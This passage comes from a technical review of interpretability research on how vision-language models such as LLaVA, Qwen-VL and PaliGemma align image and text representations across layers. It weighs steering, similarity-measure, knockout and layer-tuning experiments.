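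An object's own patches do matter. Neo and colleagues replaced them and their immediate neighbours, about 33 image tokens, with an average image token before the first layer. LLaVA-1.5 then failed to mention the object in 72% of the cases where it had previously mentioned it, compared with 2% when 40 random tokens were replaced. This shows that the model needs information in these tokens. But the replacement removes everything they contain, including colour, shape and texture, so it doesn't show that the model uses the part that resembles a word.

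Changing only that part is a better test. Kravets and colleagues added the SAE vector for a different object to the patches of the original one. In the smaller Gemma model with DINOv2, this replaced the object in the model's description in 87 of 100 photographs when the connector had been trained to fit the text dictionaries, and in 3 of 100 when it hadn't. The contrast suggests that image tokens must fit the text features before such a change can work. It could also arise if the ordinary version's image tokens were longer vectors, since an added vector of the same strength would then have less effect on them. With CLIP, replacements succeeded in 11 photographs with this training and 22 without it. Kravets and colleagues attribute these poor results to CLIP's tendency to spread information about an object over unrelated patches.

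Feucht and colleagues managed similar changes in ordinary Qwen3-VL models without special training. They used an approximate inverse of $L$ to turn the output vector for a word into a direction $v$ for image tokens. To replace an ant with an iPod, they measured how much of the "ant" direction each image token contained, removed it, and added the "iPod" direction in proportion:

$$h'=h-\lambda v_{\mathrm{ant}}+\alpha\lambda v_{\mathrm{iPod}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{h\cdot v_{\mathrm{ant}}}{\|v_{\mathrm{ant}}\|^2}$$

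Because $\lambda$ grows with the length of the image token's vector, the change doesn't become negligible in long vectors. Patches with no trace of an ant stay almost the same. The model then described an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish resting on a green stem, so the ant's colour and surroundings had survived. In tests on 256 photographs, these directions worked better than the words' output vectors. This may help explain why *Did I See It or Think It?* found that adding text vectors to image positions never led the model to name the concept. The word's vector may need translating into the form that image tokens use for that concept.

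The replacement worked best when $\alpha$ was well above 1, making the new concept stronger than the old one had been. It changed every layer at once, so it can't show which layers the model reads the concept in. Neo and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5 by preventing the last token from attending to the object's patches and their neighbours over ten layers at a time. Accuracy didn't change when they blocked layers 1 to 10, but fell by 18% when they blocked layers 15 to 24.

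## Matching images and captions in the middle layers

The lenses in the previous section match single patches with words. Wu and colleagues also compare a whole photograph with its caption, running the model separately on each. Their evidence on images is less specific about which layers are involved than their evidence on translated sentences.

### The semantic hub as an inequality

The semantic hub hypothesis predicts that a photograph is closer to its own caption than to an unrelated one in the middle layers. For a photograph $x$, its caption $c$ and an unrelated caption $u$, this means that

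$$\cos\left(h^l(x),\,h^l(c)\right)>\cos\left(h^l(x),\,h^l(u)\right)$$

at intermediate layers $l$. In their general method, $h^l$ is the hidden state at the last position of the input after layer $l$.

This condition is easy to satisfy. In the earlier toy example, the dog photograph has a raw cosine of 0.04 with "dog" and 0 with "teapot", so it meets the condition even though it is nearly perpendicular to both. A layer that distinguished only indoor scenes from outdoor ones, in both pictures and captions, would also meet it on average. The inequality may therefore hold at many layers, including the first, so locating a hub also requires finding where the gap between the two sides is largest.

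Wu and colleagues tested the prediction with 1,000 COCO photographs in LLaVA-7B and in Chameleon-7B, which learnt images and text together in one network. In both models, matching images and captions had more similar representations than mismatched ones.

They plot the gap at each layer but don't say where it peaks or how large it gets. They point to the middle layers for translations and the intermediate layers for sounds and their labels. For photographs, they say only that matching captions are closer than chance would predict.

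An average gap can also hide many failures. If one photograph is closer to its own caption by 0.30 and two others are closer to an unrelated caption by 0.05 each, the average gap is still 0.07 in favor of the correct captions, although two of the three photographs violate the inequality. Counting how often a photograph's own caption is the nearest of all 1,000 would be a more direct test.

### Colours and nouns in single patches

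Wu and colleagues also gave LLaVA four plain images, in red, green, blue and black, and applied the logit lens to all 2,304 patches. The share of patches whose nearest word in the whole vocabulary was the name of the image's colour peaked at just over 20% in the intermediate layers. As a baseline, they counted how often the nearest word was "white", which none of the images showed.

A fifth of the patches is far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries, but the figure is hard to generalise. All the patches of a plain image look alike, so the test has closer to four independent cases than 2,304. The prompt also asked for the colour before presenting the image, so every patch could attend to the question. This may lead the model to represent the patches in terms of the word that would answer the question, although the question can't reveal that an image is red.

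Photographs are a more realistic test. At every patch, Wu and colleagues added up the logit-lens probabilities of all the nouns in the photograph's caption. They did the same for the caption that shared the fewest nouns with the real one. The real caption's nouns scored higher in both models. This is an easier test than a comparison with a randomly chosen caption, which would sometimes mention the same people or furniture.

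A stricter version used COCO's outlines of objects. A patch was labeled "dog" if a dog filled more than half of it, and the probability of that label was compared with that of a random category. In LLaVA, the right label was much more probable than the random one, whose probability was close to zero. In Chameleon, the right label was more probable at only one middle layer, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

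### Replacing a colour with a word

Wu and colleagues intervened in Chameleon to test whether it uses the shared space, since similarity alone doesn't show this. They gave it images containing two colours, such as red and blue, and asked which colours it saw. At the positions of the red patches, they replaced the hidden states from a chosen layer onwards with a vector made from words, such as the output-matrix vector for "green" minus the one for "red". They left the blue patches alone and counted an answer as a success only if it named both green and blue.

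The blue patches serve as a control. Inserting a vector for "green" might make the model more likely to write "green" whatever the image shows, which would look like a success in a test with only one colour. With blue patches included, this bias would also make the answer about blue wrong. At the best starting layer, the intervention succeeded in more than 80% of the 48 combinations.

Chameleon can therefore use a vector made from words in place of an image token, at least for colours. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, by contrast, adding word vectors to image tokens never led the model to name the concept. One difference is that Wu and colleagues replaced the image tokens' hidden states, which removed the original colour as well as inserting a new one.

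It is less clear that Chameleon treats the new colour as part of the picture. The model might process the altered positions like words in the prompt and simply repeat them. Wu and colleagues respond to a similar objection by noting how their intervention differs from mixed text and images. Chameleon never receives half an image in training, the inserted vector appears at every replaced position rather than once, and it stays constant across layers, unlike the hidden state of a real word. These differences make the success more surprising, but they don't rule out copying. Correct answers to questions that require reasoning about the new colour would be better evidence. Wu and colleagues tried asking for a flag with the two colours and asking where the colours were, but Chameleon couldn't answer these questions even without the intervention.

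The replacement continues from the starting layer through the last layer, so success from layer 10 shows that the model still reads the colour at layer 10 or later, but not at which layer. The causal evidence also comes from the model with the weaker match between patches and labels, and Wu and colleagues report no such replacement in LLaVA.

### Networks trained separately

Joint training could itself create the match between images and captions. Networks trained separately show how much similarity arises without it, and at what depth in each network. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, gave 1,000 COCO photographs to vision models such as DINOv2, and the captions to language models including BLOOM and OpenLLaMA. Cosines can't compare vectors from different networks, so He and colleagues fitted a linear map from one set of vectors to the other:

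$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\ \|XW-Y\|_2^2+\lambda\|W\|_F^2$$

Here the rows of $X$ are image vectors, the rows of $Y$ are caption vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The score is the average correlation between predicted and actual values on examples left out of the fitting. Swapping $X$ and $Y$ gives the score in the other direction.

Scores were low in the earliest layers of both networks and rose through the middle and later ones. He et al. describe this as a peak in the mid-to-late layers, though a rise that levels off near the end would fit their description of the results almost as well. Even early language layers could predict late vision layers, but early vision layers predicted every language layer poorly.

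They then altered the photographs. Turning them grey or rotating them by 15 degrees didn't lower the scores, but removing the background did, and removing the foreground objects lowered them further. Cutting captions down to their nouns, or to nouns and verbs, made them harder to predict from images, and scrambling the word order had the largest effect. None of these changes to the captions lowered the scores for predicting images from text.

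He and colleagues conclude that the alignment depends on meaning rather than appearance. The caption results support this, but the image results are weaker evidence, because cutting out part of a photograph changes its appearance far more than a small rotation does. With three other families of language models, turning the photographs grey did lower the scores slightly, perhaps because captions mention colours. The alteration tests used vectors from the penultimate layer, so they show that meaning matters near the end of the networks, but not whether it matters in the middle.

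Averaging the vectors of several captions for the same photograph improved the match, with gains up to about ten captions. Averaging brought no improvement when the image-caption pairs were shuffled. A single caption evidently captures only part of what an image representation has in common with text, which bears on Wu and colleagues' method.

### The best layer depends on the training

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, found that the layer of a vision model that best matches captions depends on how the model was trained. They joined the five captions of each photograph in the Flickr30k dataset into one text and gave it to DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model. They averaged the tokens in each network, then used information imbalance to compare DeepSeek-V3 at a normalised depth of about 0.6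 with every layer of two vision models.

For DINOv2, the match was strongest at the last layer, where the imbalance was about 0.10 from captions to images and 0.30 from images to captions. For iGPT, it was strongest at a normalised depth of about 0.4, where the imbalances were 0.40 and 0.60. The same layers were also best when Acevedo and colleagues compared different photographs of the same kind of object, without any text.

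The training objectives may explain this. iGPT has to predict pixels from its final layers, so the layers after the middle probably return to low-level detail. DINOv2 doesn't predict pixels, and its training prepares the final layer for other uses, such as dividing an image into objects. Alignment in the middle layers may therefore be typical of networks that predict the same kind of data they take as input, rather than of neural networks in general.

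CLIP's encoders produced a flatter curve, with a lowest imbalance of about 0.25. Training on matching pairs seems to spread the correspondence over more layers, but DINOv2 and DeepSeek-V3 matched more closely, reaching 0.10 without any joint training. CLIP's text encoder accepts only short texts, so Acevedo and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions short enough for it. DINOv2 and DeepSeek-V3 still had the lower imbalance, at 0.11 against CLIP's 0.18.

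In both studies, captions predicted images better than images predicted captions, probably because two photographs can have similar representations for reasons that their captions don't mention. But photographs with similar captions usually show the same objects, which a good vision model represents.

In the language model layers, the match with images levelled off after a normalised depth of about 0.6. This fits the layer offset proposed in the previous section. If a vision-language model's encoder behaves like DINOv2, the image representation is already most similar to text when it enters the language model, while the caption still has to pass through more than half of the layers to reach a comparable stage.

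### Later alignment in generated text

Within a single language model, the best layer can depend on which text tokens a study uses. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B captions from Wikipedia but no images. They asked it to imagine seeing what each caption described and let it write 128 tokens. They then compared its hidden states with DINOv2's vectors for the corresponding images, using a version of CKA that corrects for inflation from small samples.

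Hidden states from the prompt, which contained the caption, aligned best with the images in intermediate layers, while those from the generated text aligned well in late layers. In the final layer, the alignment score was 0.41 for the average over the generated tokens and 0.18 for the average over the prompt. The model, images and measure were the same, so the difference must come from the choice of tokens.

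Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference in depth. One possible reason is that late layers prepare the next word. While the model is describing a scene, the next word is usually about that scene, so even the late layers contain relevant information. At the end of a caption, the next word could be almost anything. If this is right, similarity may fall after the middle layers only because the last token of a caption is a poor place to look for the shared meaning in late layers, and the model may not have lost that meaning.

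### The case for the final layers

*Process then Retrieve* is the most direct challenge to the idea of a hub in the middle layers. Its workshop version, from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, reports significant alignment and attention to images only in the final layers of Google's PaliGemma-3B and of Qwen2-VL. A longer version from November 2026 adds PaliGemma2-10B. Most of the experiments used 100 to 200 images and had the models count the objects in each one.

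Part of the evidence comes from how much image tokens change between layers. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, the cosine similarity between an image token's hidden states in successive layers stayed high through layer 10, then declined to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. *Process then Retrieve* interprets the decline as image tokens moving towards text. But the calculation doesn't involve any text, so an image token that moved away from its caption would produce the same decline.

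Representations can change a lot over many layers even when successive layers are very similar. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a turn of about 8 degrees, so ten such turns in the same direction would add up to about 81 degrees, leaving a cosine of about 0.15 between the first and last states. Other studies compared image tokens with their input states and found them fairly stable, but this curve can't show that.

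The paper also measures how much each layer changes the hidden states, but it interprets the results differently for different models. In PaliGemma-3B, it takes small updates to image tokens as a sign that the model has not yet integrated them. In Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, it describes small updates to both modalities in layers 4 to 20 as "a long phase of cross-modal fusion". In the 42-layer PaliGemma2-10B, it places fusion in layers 25 to 36, where the updates to the two modalities are similar in size. By the paper's account, Qwen2-VL and PaliGemma2-10B therefore begin combining images and text well before their final layers.

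The attention results are also difficult to interpret and don't support a firm conclusion about when the model starts using the image. In PaliGemma-3B, the last token's average attention to image tokens was between 0.0002 and 0.0009 in most layers and peaked at 0.0013 in layer 16, while its average attention to text tokens was around 0.005. But an image has 1,024 tokens, so an average of 0.0013 per token would add up to 133% of all attention, which is impossible. If the figures are totals instead, image and text together receive less than 1% of the attention.

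In Qwen2-VL, image tokens could not attend to the text, because the image came before the question in the prompt and the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. The lack of attention therefore doesn't support the paper's claim of a bias towards text.

Another experiment examined why image tokens receive little attention. Replacing a few image tokens at the input with the most similar words from the image's caption increased attention to those positions. The proposed explanation is that images arrive already processed, so they need less attention than words do. That could be true, but the experiment doesn't rule out that a word may attract attention because it matches other text in the prompt or because its vector has a different length.

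Late attention to an image might also depend on the question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found two routes from image to answer. In one, the visual information stays in the image tokens until the final token reads it in later layers. In the other, the question's tokens collect it first and pass it on. The route a model used depended on the task, so results from a single counting question may not generalise. Both routes concern when a model reads the image, not when an image token resembles its caption. For example, a token could match the caption from layer 5 but remain unread until layer 15.

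### Measure, pooling or model

The choice of similarity measure alone probably doesn't explain why some studies find a middle peak and others a late one. Acevedo and colleagues compared English sentences with their Italian translations inside DeepSeek-V3, applying information imbalance, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap to the same hidden states. The match was strongest in the central layers by all three measures, whether the vectors came from the last token or from an average of 20 tokens. The main exception came when they joined the 20 tokens into one vector of more than 140,000 numbers. CKA was then also very high in the initial layers, where the other two measures showed little similarity, probably because the vectors had so many dimensions. This test used only text, but it suggests that switching between reasonable measures won't usually move a peak from the middle to the end.

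Averaging tokens instead of using only the last one raised the highest neighbour overlap from about 0.1 to 0.4, but the overlap peaked in the central layers either way. Wu and colleagues' use of the last token could therefore make their gap smaller without much changing the layers where it appears. The part of the text the tokens come from can matter more, as the difference between prompt and generated tokens in Qwen3-14B shows.

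*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* found a difference between two models by applying the logit lens while they processed an image that contradicted a written statement. LLaVA-v1.6's answer stabilized in the middle layers, whereas Qwen2.5-VL's switched sharply in late layers. But LLaVA's answer matched the image in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 80.7% for Qwen2.5-VL. The difference in layers may therefore reflect how each model resolves a conflict, rather than where its image and text representations become similar.

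Wu and colleagues and *Process then Retrieve* disagree mainly because they measure different things. Wu and colleagues measure whether a photograph resembles its caption, while *Process then Retrieve* mostly measures how much image tokens change and how much attention they receive. Repeating the caption comparison on PaliGemma-3B, with averaged tokens as well as the last token, would show whether its images match their captions only near the end of the model.

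Studies that compare image representations with text representations provide better evidence for late alignment than the stability of image tokens in PaliGemma does. The sparse autoencoder results in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* are one example. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compared image tokens with the corresponding text tokens in equivalent tasks and found that they became aligned only towards the later layers.

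## What visual instruction tuning changes in the middle layers

Similarity scores can show where images and captions are similar inside a model, but not whether the model relies on those layers. Palacios and colleagues tested this by disabling parts of layers in working models and by retraining two models with many of their layers frozen. Six of their seven models are adapter-based: two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (OneVision for short), InternVL2-8B and Cambrian-8B. The seventh, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, keeps the image out of the sequence and processes it through separate attention layers.

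Adapter-based models are usually trained in two stages. In LLaVA-1.5, the first stage trains only the connector, on 558,000 image-text pairs. The second, visual instruction tuning, trains the connector and the language model together on 665,000 instruction-answer examples. Palacios and colleagues argue that this second stage mainly connects images to middle layers that already represented meaning when the language model had been trained only on text.

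### Skipping layers and blocking attention

Attention knockout stops text tokens from attending to image tokens in chosen layers by setting those attention scores to minus infinity. The layers still update the image tokens. Layer skipping also blocks this attention, but it copies the image tokens' hidden states from the start of the chosen range to its end, so the layers in between don't change them. Comparing the two interventions shows whether a layer matters because text tokens attend to image tokens there or because the layer updates the image tokens.

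Palacios and colleagues averaged scores across six benchmarks and rescaled them so that 1 stands for the intact model and 0 for a model without image tokens. On VQAv2, for example, LLaVA-7B gets 76.6% of answers right with the image and 42.4% without it, so a rescaled score of 0.9 would correspond to about 73%.

When image tokens skipped the first six layers, the average stayed above 0.9. This agrees with the earlier result from *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* and fits the mid-layer leap found by Krojer and colleagues. Performance had fallen to chance by the time the skipped range covered about half the network. When Palacios and colleagues skipped five layers at a time, the most damaging window was near layer 8 in LLaVA-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in OneVision-4B. Skipping windows at either end of the network did no harm.

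In LLaVA-7B, knockout and skipping did damage in the same layers. This was probably mainly because text tokens could no longer get information from the image, while the image tokens themselves needed little processing. In OneVision-4B, however, knockout had no effect between layers 6 and 12 but skipping did great damage, so these layers must change the image tokens in a way that the text tokens depend on later. The claim in *Process then Retrieve* that image representations undergo little or no transformation evidently doesn't extend to this model.

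With text-only prompts, however, skipping just a few early layers brought performance on language benchmarks close to chance, and skipping a small window of layers was harmless only in the second half of the network. Palacios and colleagues suggest that early layers assemble word fragments into words and phrases, a step image tokens don't need. But the comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the text experiment skipped layers for the whole prompt, while in the image experiment the question still passed through every layer. Skipping layers only for the tokens of a caption would be a fairer test.

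### Does LLaVA read the image earlier?

An older knockout study found that the question's tokens take in some of the image information in the very first layers. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) stopped the question's tokens from attending to the image in the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B. Blocking attention around layers 0 to 4 lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60% on average, and blocking it around layer 10 lowered that probability by about 21% for four of the six question types.

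Most of the early drop came from patches outside the objects mentioned in the question, while most of the later drop came from patches of those objects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question's tokens first receive general information about the scene and then the relevant details.

This seems to conflict with the finding that early layers are dispensable, but the studies measured different things. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.36, a 60% drop, that answer may still be the most likely one, and a benchmark that counts correct answers would then show no damage. Model size also matters, since the early drop was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version in which Palacios and colleagues found the most damaging window near layer 8. The early layers may therefore pass on information that raises the probability of the right answer but usually isn't needed to select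 it.

All six benchmarks in the skipping experiment also ask for short answers, and *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* found that longer outputs depend on image tokens in deeper layers. However, *What's in the Image?* (2024) found the middle layers especially important even for full descriptions of images. Blocking generated tokens from attending to the image from layer 40 onwards had hardly any effect. Letting them attend to it only in layers 20 to 40 recovered details missing from the prompt's text tokens.

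Knockout shows where text tokens read the image, which need not be where image tokens resemble text.

### From the class to the answer letter

After attention has moved information from the image to the last token of the prompt, that token's hidden state should reflect what the picture shows. Palacios and colleagues tested this with seven image collections covering everyday objects, food, flowers, scenes and textures. They took ten classes from each collection and asked the model to choose each picture's class from ten lettered options. The letters changed from picture to picture, so "dog" might be option A for one and option F for the next. At every layer, they found the 30 nearest neighbours of each last-token hidden state and counted how many came from pictures of the same class.

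Changing the letters separates the content of the picture from the answer. If the hidden states group by content, two pictures of dogs will be neighbours even when the answer is A for one and F for the other. If they group by answer, a dog picture's neighbours will be pictures of all kinds that share its letter, and only about a tenth of them will show dogs.

The average share of same-class neighbours peaked at 0.9 between normalised depths of 0.3 and 0.5, then fell below 0.4 as the hidden states regrouped by letter. This is good evidence that late layers specialise in the output, because the grouping changes while the picture and the question stay the same.

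A second test supports this interpretation. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, a simple classifier trained on the last token's hidden states matched the full model's accuracy by layer 14 to 20, depending on the model. The logit lens reached the same accuracy only in later layers. The information needed to choose an answer is therefore available well before the output matrix can convert it into a letter.

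Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, found a similar division in LLaVA-1.5 by changing the wording of a question. They showed the model photographs of dogs, asked whether the image showed an animal, and trained a classifier at each layer to identify the breed from the last token. They then tested the same classifiers on altered prompts. Replacing "show" with "feature" cut accuracy by about 40% at layer 13, but accuracy recovered in later layers. When they asked for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no", accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then declined. They interpret layers 12 to 15 as determining the answer and later layers as putting it into the requested format.

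The decline after layer 15 fits the regrouping by letter, but the other boundaries are less certain. A classifier can fail on a reworded prompt because the new wording shifts every hidden state by a similar amount, even if the breed is as easy to recognise as before. The model also doesn't need the breed to answer the question. Yu and Lee found the same order of stages in LLaVA-Next with Llama 3 and in Qwen2-VL, though Qwen2-VL used fewer layers for initial image processing and more for reasoning.

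LLaVA-1.5-13B determines the answer word first and capitalises it in later layers. Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token and found that the lower-case form of the answer, such as "wood", reached a probability of roughly 20% to 70% in the middle layers. That probability then fell almost to zero as the probability of the capitalised form, "Wood", rose.

All these results come from the last token, where the model has to produce an answer. Image tokens may not follow the same pattern in the late layers, because the model doesn't produce an answer at those positions.

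### Image prompts and caption prompts

Palacios and colleagues tested whether images and matching captions lead to the same representation. They measured the information imbalance between the last tokens of image prompts and caption prompts before and after tuning, comparing every layer of one prompt with every layer of the other.

Tuning had a large effect in the middle of the network. In LLaVA-7B, it reduced the imbalance by at least 85% in layers 6 to 16, which would take a value of 0.4 down to 0.06 or less. In OneVision-4B, it did so in layers 9 to 25. The layers with the lowest imbalance after tuning are close to those that the other tests pick out:

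| Model | Most damaging five-layer window | Most same-class neighbours | Classifier levels off | Lowest imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B (32 layers) | Near layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layers 6–13 |
| InternVL2-8B (32 layers) | Near layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 | Layers 8–13 |
| OneVision-4B (36 layers) | Near layer 16 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layers 16–22 |

On every test, the relevant layers come latest in OneVision-4B, but the tests aren't independent. The last token can represent a dog only after attention has brought in information about the dog, so the class can't appear before the layers where knockout is damaging. The agreement shows a consistent sequence of events at the text positions, but it doesn't count as four separate confirmations that image and text representations become similar there.

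"Before tuning" also means different things for different models. LLaVA's language model had not yet been trained on images, whereas OneVision had an intermediate stage that trained all the parameters on 85 million image-text pairs. If OneVision's starting checkpoint comes after that stage, as the training sequence suggests, its before-and-after comparison covers only the last part of the language model's training on images.

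Caption prompts predicted the neighbours of image prompts better than the reverse, especially in layers 17 to 27 of OneVision-4B. Palacios and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the language model's original training on text. Incomplete captions could also cause the asymmetry. Acevedo and colleagues found an asymmetry in the same direction between separate networks, one of which was trained only on images, so training on text can't be the whole explanation.

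The low imbalance means that the model ends up with similar information about a scene whether it is given a picture or a description. It doesn't mean that the image tokens resemble the caption's tokens, because the comparison involves only the last token.

### The image tokens themselves

Palacios and colleagues also compared the image and caption tokens directly in LLaVA-7B. They averaged the hidden states of the last 173 of the 576 image tokens and, separately, those of the caption tokens, then calculated the imbalance in both directions. The table gives the mean of the two imbalances for image and text from the same group of layers. Lower values indicate a better match.

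| Layers | Before tuning | After tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | −21% |
| 6–17 | 0.47 | 0.33 | −30% |
| 18–32 | 0.13 | 0.14 | +7% |

Visual instruction tuning improved the match between image and text representations most in the middle layers, as the main argument predicts. But the match was far better in the late layers, where it was already good before the language model had learnt anything from images. A difference in processing stage doesn't explain this, because the imbalance was still 0.29 when the researchers compared middle-layer image tokens with late-layer text.

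The layers that tuning changes most for image tokens are therefore not the layers where those tokens match text best. The match in late layers is consistent with the sparse autoencoder results of Venhoff and colleagues, who also kept the language model frozen.

The choice of tokens may exaggerate the difference between layers. If the patches run from top to bottom, the last 173 cover roughly the bottom third of the picture, which might show a carpet while the caption describes a dog. These tokens can attend to all the earlier patches, so they may contain more information about the dog in later layers. Averaging all 576 tokens would show how much of the late improvement comes from the choice of tokens.

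A retrieval test gives some evidence that image and text representations are most similar in the middle layers. Palacios and colleagues averaged the tokens of each image and each caption, then ranked the candidates by distance at every layer. They report that they found the same middle region as in their other tests. Retrieval requires an image to be close to its own caption, whereas information imbalance requires only that the two sets share neighbours. Image tokens could therefore be closest to their captions in the middle layers even if the two sets' neighbours match best near the final layer.

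### Training only the middle layers

If tuning mainly works through the middle layers, training those layers alone should be enough. Palacios and colleagues repeated visual instruction tuning but trained only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-7B or layers 8 to 25 of OneVision-4B. For comparison, they trained all the other layers and the embedding and output matrices instead. They also trained the connector in every run, and the vision encoder in the OneVision runs.

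Across 20 benchmarks, the middle layers of LLaVA-7B reached 98.9% of the score from full tuning, compared with about 94% for the other layers. In OneVision-4B, the figures were 100.4% and about 98%. Training only the middle also took 14% less time for LLaVA and 24% less for OneVision. Most of the advantage came from answering questions:

| Score as a percentage of full tuning | LLaVA-7B, layers 6–16 | LLaVA-7B, other layers | OneVision-4B, layers 8–25 | OneVision-4B, other layers |
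|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.5 | 92.9 | 101.1 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 99.5 | 94.1 | 99.4 | 95.2 |
| Choosing the right caption | 99.2 | 98.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.7 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 99.4 |

LLaVA's result is more impressive because training the 11 middle layers worked better than training 21 others. Palacios and colleagues also trained blocks of eight consecutive layers at different depths, so that they could compare equal numbers of layers. In both models, the best blocks were in the early-to-middle layers and overlapped substantially with the regions they had chosen.

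Some benchmarks hide the differences because a model can do well without looking. On ScienceQA, LLaVA-7B scores 67.8% with the image and 64.3% without it, so a model that ignored every picture would keep 95% of the full score. Palacios and colleagues therefore measured how much each benchmark relies on images:

$$\mathrm{IR}=\frac{s_{\mathrm{image}}-s_{\mathrm{no\ image}}}{s_{\mathrm{image}}}$$

This is an average over four models. For one of them, InternVL2-8B, the value is 0.23 on ScienceQA and 0.85 on ChartQA, which asks about charts. Across 18 benchmarks, the advantage of training the middle layers tended to be larger where the image mattered more, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 in both LLaVA and OneVision.

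### How much the other layers can learn

The layers outside the middle still did well, particularly in OneVision, where they lost only about 2% of the score. This weakens any claim that the middle layers are necessary for learning to use images. But OneVision may have been an easy test, because all its layers had probably already learnt from 85 million image-text pairs.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs for Efficient and Effective Vision-Language Training*, found that training layers spread throughout the network worked better than training any single block. They tuned eight of the 32 layers in a model based on Llama 3, Bunny-Llama-3-8B-V, using LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves. These are the averages over ten visual benchmarks:

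| Layers trained | Average score | Percentage of full tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 62.2 | 100 |
| Eight, spread evenly | 61.8 | 99.4 |
| 8–15 | 60.5 | 97.3 |
| 0–7 | 60.2 | 96.9 |
| 0–3 and 28–31 | 60.1 | 96.6 |
| 16–23 | 59.5 | 95.8 |
| 24–31 | 57.3 | 92.1 |

Among blocks of consecutive layers, training the lower-middle block worked best, which agrees with Palacios and colleagues, but it beat the lowest block by only about a quarter of a point. Training four layers at each end and none in the middle worked almost as well. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, training eight evenly spread layers reached 99% of the score from full tuning, and training only the last layer reached 86%. A score of 94% for 21 outer layers is therefore less remarkable than it sounds.

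Wang and colleagues also took a fully tuned LLaVA model and restored the original language-model weights in eight layers at a time. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the correct text. On questions about documents, the tuned model's perplexity was 30.6. Restoring layers 0 to 7 raised it to 38.5, and restoring layers 8 to 15 raised it to 32.4, but restoring either block in the upper half lowered it to about 17. On questions about text in book-cover images, restoring any of the four blocks lowered perplexity slightly. Many of the upper-half changes were evidently unnecessary or harmful for these tasks, but the changes in the lowest layers mattered at least as much as those in layers 8 to 15.

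When Palacios and colleagues trained only the outer layers, the image still passed through the frozen middle layers, which kept the abilities they had gained from text. The connector and the lower layers could learn to produce vectors that the middle layers were already able to process. The experiment therefore shows which weights are most useful to change, while skipping and knockout show which layers the finished model uses.

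Training the outer layers may also have damaged LLaVA's language abilities. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a text-only test, was 41.9%, compared with 60.5% after full tuning and 61.4% after tuning the middle layers. On MMLU, also text-only, it was 35.5%, compared with about 41%. Both tests use lettered answer options, and LLaVA's visual scores also fell more on questions than on captions, so part of the gap might come from trouble with the answer format rather than with images. Language damage can't explain OneVision's smaller gap, because its text scores were almost identical in all three versions. Nor would language damage alone obviously produce the correlation with image reliance.

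The middle layers also have an advantage in text-only tuning. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuned text-only models on one fifth of their layers at a time. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when they tuned the second fifth from the input, compared with 28% when they tuned all layers. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, likewise found that changes to the middle layers' weights correlated most strongly with improvements from text-only tuning. Localised visual tuning may therefore succeed partly because some layers of a language model are easier to adapt to any new task.

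Llama-3.2-Vision-90B allows a test without retraining the language model, which stayed frozen while the full model learnt to use images. The image enters only through cross-attention layers placed after every fourth ordinary block. Palacios and colleagues switched off some of these cross-attention layers in the trained model. With only those between layers 10 and 65 active, the model's score was 103.5% of the original, and with only the others active it was 39.5%. When the range started at layer 15 instead, the scores were 99.8% and 44.6%.

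The contrast is much sharper than in the training experiments, as one would expect if the outer layers had no chance to adapt. But the chosen range covers more than half of the network, so the result is stronger evidence against the two ends than for a specific location in the middle. It also concerns only where text tokens take in information from the image. This model has no image tokens in its sequence, so it cannot show whether image tokens become more like words from layer to layer.

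## When image tokens align too late to be used

In LLaVA-7B, image tokens share the most neighbours with caption tokens in the late layers, but the text tokens get most of their information from the image around layer 8. If image tokens become easier to use as they become more like words, much of that improvement comes too late for the text tokens to benefit. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) argue that this delay partly explains why models often do worse on a task posed in pictures than on the same task in words. They tested the idea by feeding image tokens from later layers back into earlier ones.

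### One task, two circuits

Nikankin and colleagues tested three adapter-based models on five tasks, each written in an image version and an equivalent text version. The table gives each model's accuracy on the text version, then on the image version.

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects of one kind | 79.3 / 70.9 | 49.3 / 66.1 | 89.3 / 73.4 |
| Arithmetic with two numbers | 99.2 / 67.6 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 99.0 / 87.5 |
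| Naming the colour of, say, the third object | 86.8 / 74.2 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 76.1 / 46.0 |
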